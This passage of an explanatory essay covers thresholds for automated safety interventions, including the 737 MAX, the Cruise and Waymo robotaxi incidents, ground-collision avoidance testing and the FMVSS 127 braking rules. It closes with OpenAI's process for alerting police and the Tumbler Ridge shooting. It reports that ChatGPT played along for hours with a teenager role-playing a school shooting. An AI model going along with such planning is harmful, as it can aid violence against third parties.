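- The two flight control computers check each other's stabiliser commands and shut down faulty ones.
- The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every aircraft.

Boeing also revised or added eight crew procedures, and pilots had to complete new training. An earlier version of MCAS, on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767, already compared two sensors, according to HeraldNet.

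### A safe state that did harm

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but hit her at about 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis is in the report Cruise filed, found no broken equipment and no software fault that could have contributed. The car's laser sensors could barely detect the woman just before the impact because she was so low and close. They detected only her raised leg, which was to one side, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. It responded by moving the car out of traffic, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an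 error in its map kept the software from recognizing this.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) criticises the term "minimal risk condition", the industry's name for the state the robotaxi was trying to reach. The term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but by then it was already moving. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote help and not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it.

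The threshold formula supports him. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is trapped is below about 0.1%. Cruise's software treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian when it responded to a collision. After the car hit such an object, the software had no basis for putting the chance that someone was underneath that low.

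Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software and told regulators that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Cars that stay put will sometimes block traffic after minor bumps that hurt nobody. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic in this way may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so quickly after a collision.

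### When every car stops at once

Two years later, cars that waited for help caused a different problem in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. The company announced shortly after 7 p.m. that it was suspending service, according to Mission Local (2025), and resumed the next afternoon.

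If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait 12 minutes. The same team would seem to have plenty of capacity if eight requests arrived a minute on an ordinary day.

Stopping to ask was a reasonable safe state for one car, but a power cut affects every car in the area, so the designer also has to consider what happens if they all stop at once. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A safe state that relies on remote staff therefore needs an alternative for when nobody can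 reach the car.

Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to update its emergency plans and its training for first responders. The software change should shorten the queues, but it removes some human checks. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the power cut, and a remote worker might notice that a car has misread an officer's signals.

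Whether the car should wait for a person depends on how much harm a mistake could do. After a collision, as in the Cruise accident, moving could kill someone, so the car should wait even if it blocks the road. When a power cut leaves a signal dark, the car can already follow a rule that human drivers use, and it should ask a person only if something else looks wrong.

### Comparing independent sensors

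A system that compares sensors can avoid acting on one bad reading. If two sensors disagree, the system can't tell which is wrong, so it usually has to hold back. With a third sensor, it can follow the majority. The figures in the table are invented. They assume that each sensor misses 1 emergency in 100, gives a false reading in 1 ordinary situation in 10,000, and makes its mistakes independently.

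| The system acts when | Missed emergencies | Needless interventions per 100 million ordinary situations |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor detects an emergency | 1% | 10,000 |
| Both of two sensors agree | 2% | 1 |
| At least two of three sensors agree | 0.03% | 3 |

As with the drunk-driving lockout, a second sensor nearly eliminates false activations but doubles the misses. A third reduces both errors compared with a single sensor but requires more equipment. These gains shrink if ice, a software flaw or a careless mechanic affects several sensors at once.

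The permitted difference between sensor readings is also a threshold. The FAA explains that Boeing's limit of 5.5 degrees allows for normal variation between sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage. A lower limit would switch MCAS off needlessly, and a higher one would let through more false readings.

Whether holding back is acceptable depends on what the system does. The 737 MAX can fly without MCAS, and tests by Boeing and the FAA confirmed that its basic stall behaviour meets the rules either way, so a missed activation does little harm. But if a defibrillator did nothing whenever its two sensors disagreed, the patient could die.

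### Limiting how strongly and how often the system acts

Sensor comparisons sometimes fail, so a designer should also limit the damage a false activation can do. Limiting the strength of each intervention lets the person overpower the system, and limiting how often the system can intervene prevents many small interventions from adding up to a large one, as they did on the 737 MAX.

Both limits weaken the response to a real emergency. Suppose automatic braking may take at most 30 mph off a car's speed. A car travelling at 50 mph towards a wall would still hit it at 20 mph, but with only 16% of its original kinetic energy, so much of the benefit remains. A limit on repetition can do more harm, because a second hazard may follow the first. Boeing's version handles this fairly well, because the limit applies to each event and not to the whole flight. MCAS can act again once the angle of attack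 has returned to normal.

A limit is most useful when the person has time to correct the system's mistake. The dive on Flight 72 came from a command that lasted less than two seconds, too short a time for anyone to oppose it. When an intervention is that abrupt, the designer has to limit its initial force.

### A simple monitor for a complex system

Modern software can be too complex for engineers to test in every situation. Run-time assurance deals with this by having a much simpler program supervise it during use. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, describes the method, which works roughly like this:

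1. The complex system proposes an action, such as a turn.
2. A monitor checks whether the action would take the aircraft too close to a fixed safety boundary, leaving enough room to recover.
3. If it would, a switch transfers control to a simple backup, which might level the wings and climb.
4. Once the aircraft is safely inside the boundary, the switch can return control to the complex system.

Engineers then need to prove that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, which is far easier than proving that the complex system works. The monitor also needs reliable data. If a monitor for MCAS had read the same faulty sensor, it would have let every command through.

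The Cruise accident shows how useful a simple check can be. The car's software never detected that the car was dragging a person, but a routine check found that one wheel was turning differently from the others and stopped the car. Without that check, Koopman notes, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A stricter monitor could have kept the brakes on after any collision until a remote worker released them.

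A monitor also makes both kinds of error. If its boundary is too cautious, it will interrupt safe manoeuvres. It can also block a justified override. For example, a monitor that forbids steep climbs at low speed might stop a ground-collision avoidance system from making the only climb that clears a ridge. The designer can reduce this risk by letting the monitor compare the dangers of acting and of holding back, but each addition makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify.

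### Disconnecting the system and handing back control

People need a way to stop a system that is acting on a false emergency. The control should be within reach, and people should be able to use it without first working out what has gone wrong. The cut-out switches on the 737 MAX were within reach, but pilots had to recognise that the stabiliser was the problem before they would know to use them.

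Driverless cars may be harder for people to stop. NHTSA has proposed letting carmakers leave out the brake pedal in vehicles designed only for automated driving, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*. The agency worries that passengers could misuse manual controls. It expects carmakers to provide a way to tell the car to stop, but the proposal does not require a standard button or switch. A frightened passenger, or a firefighter outside the car, would have to work out how to stop that particular model. A standard stop control would be safer, and it could make the car pull over in a suitable place instead of braking immediately.

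A disconnect is risky because people can use it to turn the system off in a real emergency. A disoriented pilot might switch off a ground-collision avoidance system just before it would have saved the aircraft. A temporary disconnect at least limits the effect of a mistaken press.

When a system gives up control, it should tell the person that it has done so, what has failed and what still works. On Flight 72, the message about the faulty unit named only one of the unit's two functions, and the crew had to infer the rest from a stream of alarms. When disagreeing sensors disable MCAS on the 737 MAX, the crew now gets one alert that MCAS has failed, which requires no action, and another that the sensors disagree, which has its own procedure.

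A system that hands over control whenever its confidence is low tends to do so in fog, heavy rain or confusing traffic, when the person is also likely to struggle. The designer should therefore measure how long people take to regain control, including those who were not paying attention, and have the system keep the vehicle stable for at least that long. If it cannot, a handover is not a safe state, and the system needs a backup that can complete the driving task without the person.

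## Testing for both errors before and after release

A design review cannot establish how often the finished system will make mistakes, so testers have to measure it. Missed emergencies and needless interventions need different tests. Real emergencies are too rare to wait for, so testers stage them, for example by driving a car at a dummy pedestrian. Ordinary situations vary so much that nobody can list in advance everything that might fool a sensor, so to find needless interventions, testers have to expose the system to a large amount of ordinary use and count how often it acts.

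Both tests have to use the same version of the system with the same settings. Otherwise a manufacturer could lower the threshold for the staged emergencies, raise it for ordinary driving, and pass both tests even if the car it sells would fail one of them.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers drive a car for 10,000 miles and it never brakes needlessly. The true rate is probably not zero, because they may simply have been lucky. A shortcut called the rule of three shows how high the rate could still be. If nothing happens in n independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The reasoning takes four steps:

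1. If the chance of an event in each trial is p, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so they set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

If each mile counts as a trial, the car could still brake needlessly up to 3 times in 10,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year might experience three or four needless brakings in that time. To support a claim of at most one needless braking in 100,000 miles, the testers would need 300,000 miles without any. If the car braked needlessly once during the test, the limit would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and they would need roughly 470,000 miles.

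The same rule applies to missed emergencies, but testing for them takes far fewer trials. A system that passes 30 staged emergencies could still miss up to 10% of emergencies, and one that passes 300 could miss up to 1%. A miss rate of 1% would be excellent, but a system that acted needlessly in 1% of ordinary situations would be unbearable, because those situations are so much more common than emergencies.

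The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. A thousand laps of one track in the same weather are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Testers also have to restart the count after a software update, unless they recorded the earlier drives and can run the new version on the recordings.

### A ground-collision system tested for both errors

In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) report one of the clearest examples of testing for both errors. Working at the University of Tulsa for the FAA, they evaluated a system designed by NASA and tuned for the Cessna 172, a popular light aircraft.

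The researchers tested the system's protection in simulation. A computer placed the aircraft at random over about 2,500 square miles of southern California, with a random speed, bank angle and wind, and an autopilot then flew it towards the ground. If the system predicted a collision, it handed control to a second autopilot, which climbed straight ahead, to the left or to the right. The researchers then compared the flight path with a detailed terrain map to see whether the aircraft had crashed.

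Across 64,493 simulated flights, the system activated 49,804 times and the aircraft crashed 771 times, a protection rate of 98.45%. All 771 crashes happened after the system had activated, so it had detected the danger but failed to avoid it. The researchers discarded one other crash, which had no activation, because the simulation had started the aircraft too close to the ground. Many of the failures happened at very low speed and in steep mountains, where a small aircraft has little power to climb away. The protection rate was lower for left turns (96.61%) than for right turns (98.78%), probably because the system predicted the aircraft's path less accurately in left turns.

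With so many trials, chance could shift the overall rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Whether the simulations resemble real accidents matters far more. The computer chose starting conditions at random, whereas pilots get into trouble in particular ways, such as flying into cloud near hills. The researchers also excluded any flight in which the system activated at the very start, because that gave it no fair chance. The 98.45% therefore measures how well the system handles these scenarios, and the share of real crashes it would prevent could be quite different.

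### What happened on ordinary flights

Hook and colleagues measured needless interventions using recordings of real Cessna 172 flights around Van Nuys Airport in Los Angeles. Most aircraft broadcast their position and speed about once a second. The researchers filled in details missing from these broadcasts, such as the bank angle, then ran the system on the completed recordings to see when it would have taken over.

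The researchers replayed 8,241 flights from January to April 2021, totalling 3,377 hours. None ended in a collision, yet the system would have activated at least once in 34.05% of them. It would have activated 6,757 times in total, or about twice an hour. The true share of affected flights may be higher, because the researchers counted a flight as two if its data had a gap of more than 30 seconds.

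Most of the activations happened close to airports, for several reasons:

- **Landing practice.** Student pilots fly "touch-and-go" circuits, in which they land or nearly land, climb away and come round again. A descent towards a runway looks much like a descent into the ground.
- **Narrow exclusion zones.** The system ignores threats inside a rectangle around each known runway. Many activations happened just outside the rectangle, as the aircraft was lining up to land.
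- **Position errors.** Satellite positioning sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway when it was actually on it, which took it out of the rectangle.
- **Unlisted landing sites.** A pilot practising emergency landings might descend towards a place that is not in the runway database.

Flights with five or more activations made up about 4% of the total, but the published figures imply that they accounted for some 43% of all activations. These were mostly training flights that triggered the system at the same point on each circuit.

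In the March data, the exclusion zones reduced the share of flights in which the system activated from 60% to 34%. Hook and colleagues suggest ignoring threats within a set distance of any airstrip instead. That would probably remove many more needless activations, but the system would then not protect a pilot about to hit a hill near the airport.

Of the 6,757 activations, the researchers judged that several during emergency-landing practice were warranted. In fewer than 1% of the flights, the recording was wrong, showing the altitude dropping almost to zero within seconds. Even so, the rate is about 2,000 times LeClair and colleagues' goal of one nuisance in 1,000 hours of cruising flight.

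The effect on a pilot's trust can be estimated from the number of unrequired activations for each fatal accident prevented. American general aviation, mainly small private aircraft, has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. Hook and colleagues cite research suggesting that ground-collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of these accidents, or about one every 390,000 hours. Pilots would experience roughly 780,000 unrequired activations per accident prevented if there were two an hour, and about 390 if there were one every 1,000 hours.

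The two halves of the evaluation are consistent. In the simulations, the aircraft usually cleared the ground by much more than the 50 feet the system was designed to allow, so the system was acting earlier than necessary. Hook and colleagues conclude that it tends towards high protection and high nuisance, and that giving up a little protection might improve the balance.

### Why 53 test flights gave a different impression

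The test flights by LeClair and colleagues described earlier, which had few nuisance activations, used a different version of NASA's software. At the rate seen in the Tulsa replay, the 53 flights would have had about 120 activations, so luck cannot explain the difference.

Several other things might explain the difference. The software was different, and experienced test crews do not fly like students practising landings. The replay also used estimated bank angles and ignored the wind, so it may have produced activations that would not happen in a real aircraft. Nobody can tell how much each factor mattered without running the same version on both kinds of flight.

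Even if the test flights had contained no nuisance activations, the true rate could, by the rule of three, be as high as one every 20 hours. Supporting the goal of one in 1,000 hours requires 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation, and the Tulsa replay was just long enough to make that possible.

Dangerous errors are even harder to test for. Showing that a system meets the proposed limit of one error that creates a risk of collision per 100,000 hours en route would take 300,000 hours without such an error, or 34 years of non-stop flying. LeClair and colleagues conclude that neither flight tests nor flight simulator sessions are likely to be enough, and that developers also need to run very large numbers of randomised simulations, as the Tulsa team did to test protection.

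To combine the results, they use the risk ratio, a measure borrowed from airliners' collision-avoidance systems. It is the number of collisions expected with the system divided by the number expected without it. Suppose a group of pilots would have 100 crashes without the system. With it, they have 15: 10 that it was never designed to prevent, 2 in which it activates but fails, and 3 that it causes. The risk ratio is 15/100, or 0.15, so the system reduces crashes by 85%.

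The ratio includes needless interventions that end in a crash but not those that merely annoy pilots, although these can still affect it indirectly. If half the pilots switched the system off because of needless interventions, there would be 50 crashes among them and 7.5 among the others, and the ratio would rise to about 0.58.

### The American standard for automatic braking

The official test for cars is much more detailed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (FMVSS 127) requires automatic braking to work at up to 90 mph when the car is about to hit another vehicle and up to 45 mph when it is about to hit a pedestrian. The track tests use lower speeds, and the car passes only if it avoids contact.

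| Staged emergency | Test speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead, driver does not brake | 6–50 mph | Day |
| Stopped car ahead, driver brakes moderately | 43–62 mph | Day |
| Car ahead moving at 12 mph, driver does not brake | 25–50 mph | Day |
| Car ahead moving at 12 mph, driver brakes moderately | 43–62 mph | Day |
| Car ahead starts to brake, with or without braking by the driver | 31 or 50 mph | Day |
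| Adult crosses the road | 6–37 mph | Day, and some tests in the dark |
| Child runs out from behind parked cars | 6–31 mph | Day |
| Adult stands in the road | 6–34 mph | Day and dark |
| Adult walks along the road, facing away | 6–40 mph | Day and dark |

Only two tests check for needless braking. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those road crews use to cover holes. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars about 15 feet apart. In both, the system must not add 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. Braking at 0.25 g slows a car by about 5 mph every second, so a car could brake noticeably for no reason and still pass.

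These are sensible choices, because a flat steel plate reflects radar strongly and a gap between two cars can resemble an obstacle. Passing shows that the car handles these two well-known cases correctly, but it provides almost no evidence about the rest of the road, however many times testers repeat the tests.

The test conditions also remove many things that might cause sensor errors. The road is dry, straight and nearly level. The sensors are clean, there is no rain or fog, and the car does not face a low sun. It does not pass under bridges or overhead signs, and nothing except the test equipment is within 24 feet of its path. Overpass shadows and guardrails on bends have set off the brakes on some trucks. FMVSS 127 does not apply to heavy trucks, but a car with the same weaknesses could pass both of the standard's false-activation tests.

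The standard is therefore much stricter about missed emergencies than about needless braking. If a carmaker lowered the braking threshold to pass the tests in the dark, the two false-activation tests might not reveal a resulting increase in needless braking. Carmakers could check for this with a replay like the one in Tulsa, running each new version on recordings of several million miles of ordinary driving and reporting how often it would have braked.

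### Phantom braking on the road

For now, American regulators learn about needless braking, which drivers call phantom braking, mostly from complaints like those of the Honda owners described earlier. NHTSA has also been investigating some Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in their lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*.

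Unnecessary braking has worse consequences in a heavy vehicle. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion article in a magazine for truckers, describes a driver whose truck braked for no reason on a snowy Michigan highway, jackknifed and nearly hit the central reservation.

Complaints can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Suppose there are 18 complaints. They would represent 18,000 incidents if one driver in 1,000 reported them, but only 36 if half did. News coverage can also cause a burst of reports without any change in the vehicles. To calculate an incident rate from complaints, an investigator needs to know how many miles the vehicles have covered and what share of incidents people report.

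### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

The benefits are easier to estimate because researchers can compare crash records for cars with and without the system. In a large 2025 comparison, PARTS, a partnership through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, found that automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% for cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and by 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. It cut crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only about 9%, which helps explain why the federal standard puts so much weight on pedestrians.

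NHTSA projects that FMVSS 127, a stricter standard for automatic braking, will save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. These figures are predictions, not measurements. By the end of 2023, the 20 carmakers that had promised to install automatic braking voluntarily had already put it in at least 95% of their new vehicles.

Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so needless braking would have to cause an injury about once every 125 million miles to offset the 24,000 injuries prevented each year. By the rule of three, a carmaker would need 375 million miles without such an injury to rule out that rate. That is too far for any test before release, but a fleet of 100,000 cars drives it in about four months.

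### The proposed delay

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed a two-year delay to FMVSS 127 that would move the main deadline to September 2031 and the deadline for small manufacturers to September 2032. Despite its title, FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes a notice of proposed rulemaking, and the deadlines won't change unless the agency issues a final rule. The proposal would also clarify how far a car may depart from the set speed during a test and add a procedure for checking that the system can detect its own malfunctions.

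The agency's main reason is that carmakers may not be ready. In the notice, which Land Line quotes, NHTSA points out that manufacturers make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale. Cars that could not meet the standard in 2029 would be illegal to sell. The agency also cites the weaknesses it found in 2025 models.

Carmakers have opposed the standard from the start. In June 2024, they petitioned NHTSA to reconsider it. That November, NHTSA clarified the rules on warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and rejected their other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation then sued. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request.

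The Alliance particularly objects to the requirement that cars avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. Its president, John Bozzella, predicts that cars built to the current standard would behave unpredictably and erratically, according to a Reuters report published in French by Boursorama (*Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). Carmakers are well placed to test this prediction about needless braking because they have millions of equipped cars on the road.

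Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, CollisionWeek reports. Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, had made a similar case when the carmakers sued. In *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*, the organisation's director of safety advocacy, William Wallace, said NHTSA had already shown that the standard was feasible and had still given carmakers five years to comply. He said current systems perform unevenly, and considered this a reason to have a standard.

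If NHTSA's projection is right, a two-year delay would eventually lead to at least 720 more deaths, minus those that carmakers prevent by improving their systems anyway. The case for a delay depends on whether needless braking would be much more common in cars that met the standard in 2029 than in cars that met it in 2031. Neither side has published the figures needed to tell. NHTSA could reasonably make any extension conditional on receiving the false-positive data it has asked for.

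### What to record after release

Once a system is in use, every journey is another trial, but only if somebody keeps a record. A useful log includes:

- the sensor readings and the estimated probability for several seconds before and after each intervention
- what the person was doing before it, and whether they resisted, cancelled or helped
- what happened next
- occasions when the estimate came close to the threshold but did not cross it
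- every time someone switches the system off, and for how long
- the miles or hours of use, without which nobody can calculate a rate
- the software version.

Cases that fell just short of the threshold for intervening matter because a log of interventions omits missed emergencies. If a car crashes without braking, investigators need to know whether it failed to detect the obstacle or detected it and rated the risk too low, because only the second problem involves the threshold.

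Engineers can also test a new version by running it alongside the old one without giving it control of the brakes. The new version receives the same sensor readings and records when it would have acted. This works like the Tulsa replay, except that it uses complete data from the vehicle's own sensors. It is a safe way to count needless interventions, but it is less good for counting prevented crashes, because nobody knows what would have happened if the new version had been in control.

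Even a complete log leaves both totals uncertain. When a car brakes automatically and no crash follows, the driver might have crashed without the intervention or might have been about to brake. Comparing crash rates across thousands of cars with and without the system avoids judging each case, though people who buy better-equipped cars may also drive more carefully. Annoyance is just as hard to count, since most people who experience a needless intervention don't report it. A company could ask a random sample of drivers a single question after an intervention, such as whether there had been anything in the road. Their answers would be a much better guide than complaints.

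### Alarm fatigue

Hospital staff call it alarm fatigue when frequent false alarms lead people to ignore real ones. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco reported in 2014 that monitors in its intensive care units sounded 187 alarms per bed per day, which is too many for a nurse to treat each one as an emergency. They checked more than 12,000 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

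Drivers seem to tolerate some systems much better than others. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety inspected cars brought to dealers for servicing. Collision warning and automatic braking were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane-departure systems were on in only 51%. One likely reason is that a lane-departure system can react several times on an ordinary trip, whereas automatic braking rarely activates. Carmakers have since made many lane systems less intrusive, so more drivers probably leave them on now.

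FMVSS 127 deals with this problem by forbidding carmakers to let drivers disable automatic braking, with a few exceptions such as police vehicles and towing. The system must also return to its normal mode each time the car starts. This keeps annoyed drivers protected, but it removes their simplest remedy if the system is faulty. It also deprives the carmaker of one of the earliest signs that something is wrong, a sudden rise in the number of people switching the system off.

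### Why users struggle to set the threshold

Instead of offering only an off switch, a system could let each user choose the threshold at which it intervenes. This seems reasonable because users differ in how much a needless intervention bothers them. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, analysed when people can set thresholds well. They found that users have difficulty working out the right setting, especially because people react strongly to false positives, and difficulty collecting the information they would need.

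An invented example shows how lopsided that information is. A driver can choose between a sensitive setting, which brakes needlessly 12 times a year and misses 5% of emergencies, and a relaxed one, which brakes needlessly twice a year and misses 20%. She has a real emergency once every ten years. If she switches to the relaxed setting, she will notice fewer needless stops within months. But it will miss only one more emergency every 67 years on average, so she will probably never see the harm. She will conclude from experience that the relaxed setting is better, whether or not it is.

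A designer with data from a million cars, by contrast, can measure both errors accurately but does not know how much a needless stop matters to a particular driver. Meyer and Sheridan advise designers to analyse users' difficulties explicitly before deciding how much control to give them. Designers could ask users about their circumstances and preferences, and have the system calculate the threshold.

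Another approach is to let people choose within safe limits. FMVSS 127 does this for the forward collision warning, which drivers may be able to adjust. Testers can select any available setting, and the car must pass with each one. The driver can choose an earlier or later warning, but not one so late that the car fails the test.

### Signs that the threshold is wrong

Some signs appear in the log long before there are enough crashes to calculate a rate.

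| The threshold may be too low if | The threshold may be too high if |
|---|---|
| people cancel most interventions within seconds, and nothing bad follows | crashes happen in which the sensors detected the hazard but the estimate stayed below the threshold |
| interventions leave far more room than necessary, as in the Tulsa simulations | the system often acts too late to do more than soften the impact |
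| interventions cluster around a harmless activity, such as landing practice | people often save themselves at the last moment while the system does nothing |
| many users switch the system off or avoid using it | the system almost never acts needlessly, although a needless intervention would do little harm |
| in a replay, a higher threshold removes many needless interventions and hardly any justified ones | in a replay, a lower threshold catches many more emergencies and adds few needless interventions |

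An engineer should rule out a fault before changing the threshold. If needless interventions begin suddenly after an update, or affect only a few vehicles, a software error or a misaligned sensor is a more likely cause than the threshold. Signs from both columns can also appear together, as when a car brakes for shadows and fails to brake for pedestrians at night. No threshold will fix both errors, so the designer needs a better detector.

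## A worked case: when a chatbot company should alert someone

A company that runs a chatbot knows little about its users beyond what they type. It cannot tell whether a user who describes a shooting owns a gun or is writing a novel. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had to answer both for alerting the police and for failing to alert them.

### How a message reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that works roughly like this:

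1. **Automated flag.** Software scans what users write and how they behave for signs of danger.
2. **Human review.** Trained staff read the flagged messages in context, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, act on it or pass it on.
3. **Ban.** If the user has broken the rules on violence, OpenAI closes the account and any others the same person holds. The user can appeal.
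4. **Investigation.** In a small number of serious cases, staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
5. **Alert.** OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. If a teenager seems to be in acute distress, it may notify a parent instead.

Most cases of rule-breaking end with a ban. American law generally stops technology companies from disclosing private conversations without a judge's permission, but it makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). The exception allows a company to report a threat but does not require it to.

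People also write about violence because they are working on a story, indulging a fantasy or testing the chatbot. A single message rarely shows why someone wrote it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time. Combining evidence across messages is sensible but easy to overdo. Suppose that each of ten messages is twice as common among future attackers as among other users. If the messages were independent evidence, together they would multiply the odds of an attack by 1,024. But a novelist who writes one violent message will probably write nine more about the same scene, so the last nine add very little evidence.

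Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, sets different rules for what Claude tells the user and what it tells anyone else. Claude's published constitution asks it to point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. But it also asks Claude to rule out, for now, reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet. The difference makes sense because an unneeded report to the police can do serious harm, while an unneeded helpline number only wastes a few seconds.

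### Why OpenAI treats self-harm differently

OpenAI's test for calling the police mentions only harm to others. To protect suicidal users' privacy, the company did not report them to the police in 2025, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025). ChatGPT instead directs them to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain, as OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains.

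Suicidal despair can pass, and someone in a crisis may be unable to weigh the decision to die, so even a soft paternalist would step in until the crisis was over. This weakens one possible argument against alerting someone, which is that a suicidal user endangers only himself.

The number of people involved is probably a better reason. ABC7 News reported it in *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. If OpenAI sent the police to just 1% of those people, that would mean 10,000 visits a week. Many of the visits would frighten someone who only wanted to talk. Others who heard about them might stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, so it couldn't suggest a helpline.

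Human therapists work under a stricter rule. In August 2025 a mother wrote in The New York Times that her 29-year-old daughter had asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage the suicide, but it did not report the danger either, which a therapist would have had to do, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). A therapist has met the client, though, and may know about earlier attempts. A duty that works for someone with a few dozen clients would produce an enormous number of mistakes at ChatGPT's scale. The comparison is still a good argument for having some step between giving a helpline number and calling the police.

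For teenagers, that step is a message to a parent who has linked accounts with them. Parents cannot read the conversations. They learn only what they need to support the child. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said that alerting the authorities may be "reasonable" when a minor expresses suicidal intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

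### Tumbler Ridge

On 1 January 2025 a man set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and OpenAI later found that he had used ChatGPT to plan it. The Star reports that the company then set up an internal channel for referring worrying activity to its investigators.

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in British Columbia who had, over several days, described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen staff debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some saw signs of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, though OpenAI did ban the account. The company later said the messages did not amount to a "credible and imminent risk" of serious physical harm to others.

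On 10 February 2026, a mass shooting killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. Van Rootselaar, who was 18, allegedly shot her mother and stepbrother at home and then six people at the secondary school, five of them children, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Police found her dead at the school. When her name became public, OpenAI discovered she had been using a second ChatGPT account.

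Staff have to judge a case on what they know at the time, so the outcome does not prove that the decision in June was wrong. OpenAI's staff also discussed a teenager in Texas, according to Mint's summary of a later Wall Street Journal investigation. He role-played shooting his teachers and classmates, and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself holding a gun. ChatGPT played along for hours. OpenAI did not report him either, and its staff know of no violence by him since. But he had identified a target and apparently had a gun, so not reporting him looks like a poor decision that happened to turn out well. The company did report a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting.

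The word "imminent" caused much of the trouble in the Tumbler Ridge case. The shooting was about eight months away when OpenAI reviewed the account, so the danger may well not have been imminent. But a designer should measure the time left until the last chance to act. Once OpenAI closed the account, it could no longer see what the user did, so the day of the ban was its last safe chance to act unless its software detected a new account.

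The police also knew things that OpenAI probably did not. They had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. An example with invented numbers shows how much that could matter. Suppose that 1 in 200 people who write such messages go on to attack someone (odds of 1 to 199), and that a police record like this one is 20 times as common among the attackers as among the others. For someone with both the messages and the record, the odds become 20 to 199, or about a 9% chance. Either piece of evidence alone would have looked weak, so a company that waits until its own evidence is strong may never find out what the police know.

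Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police had already intervened in the household without preventing it, but they had not seen the messages.

### New criteria, an apology and the lawsuits

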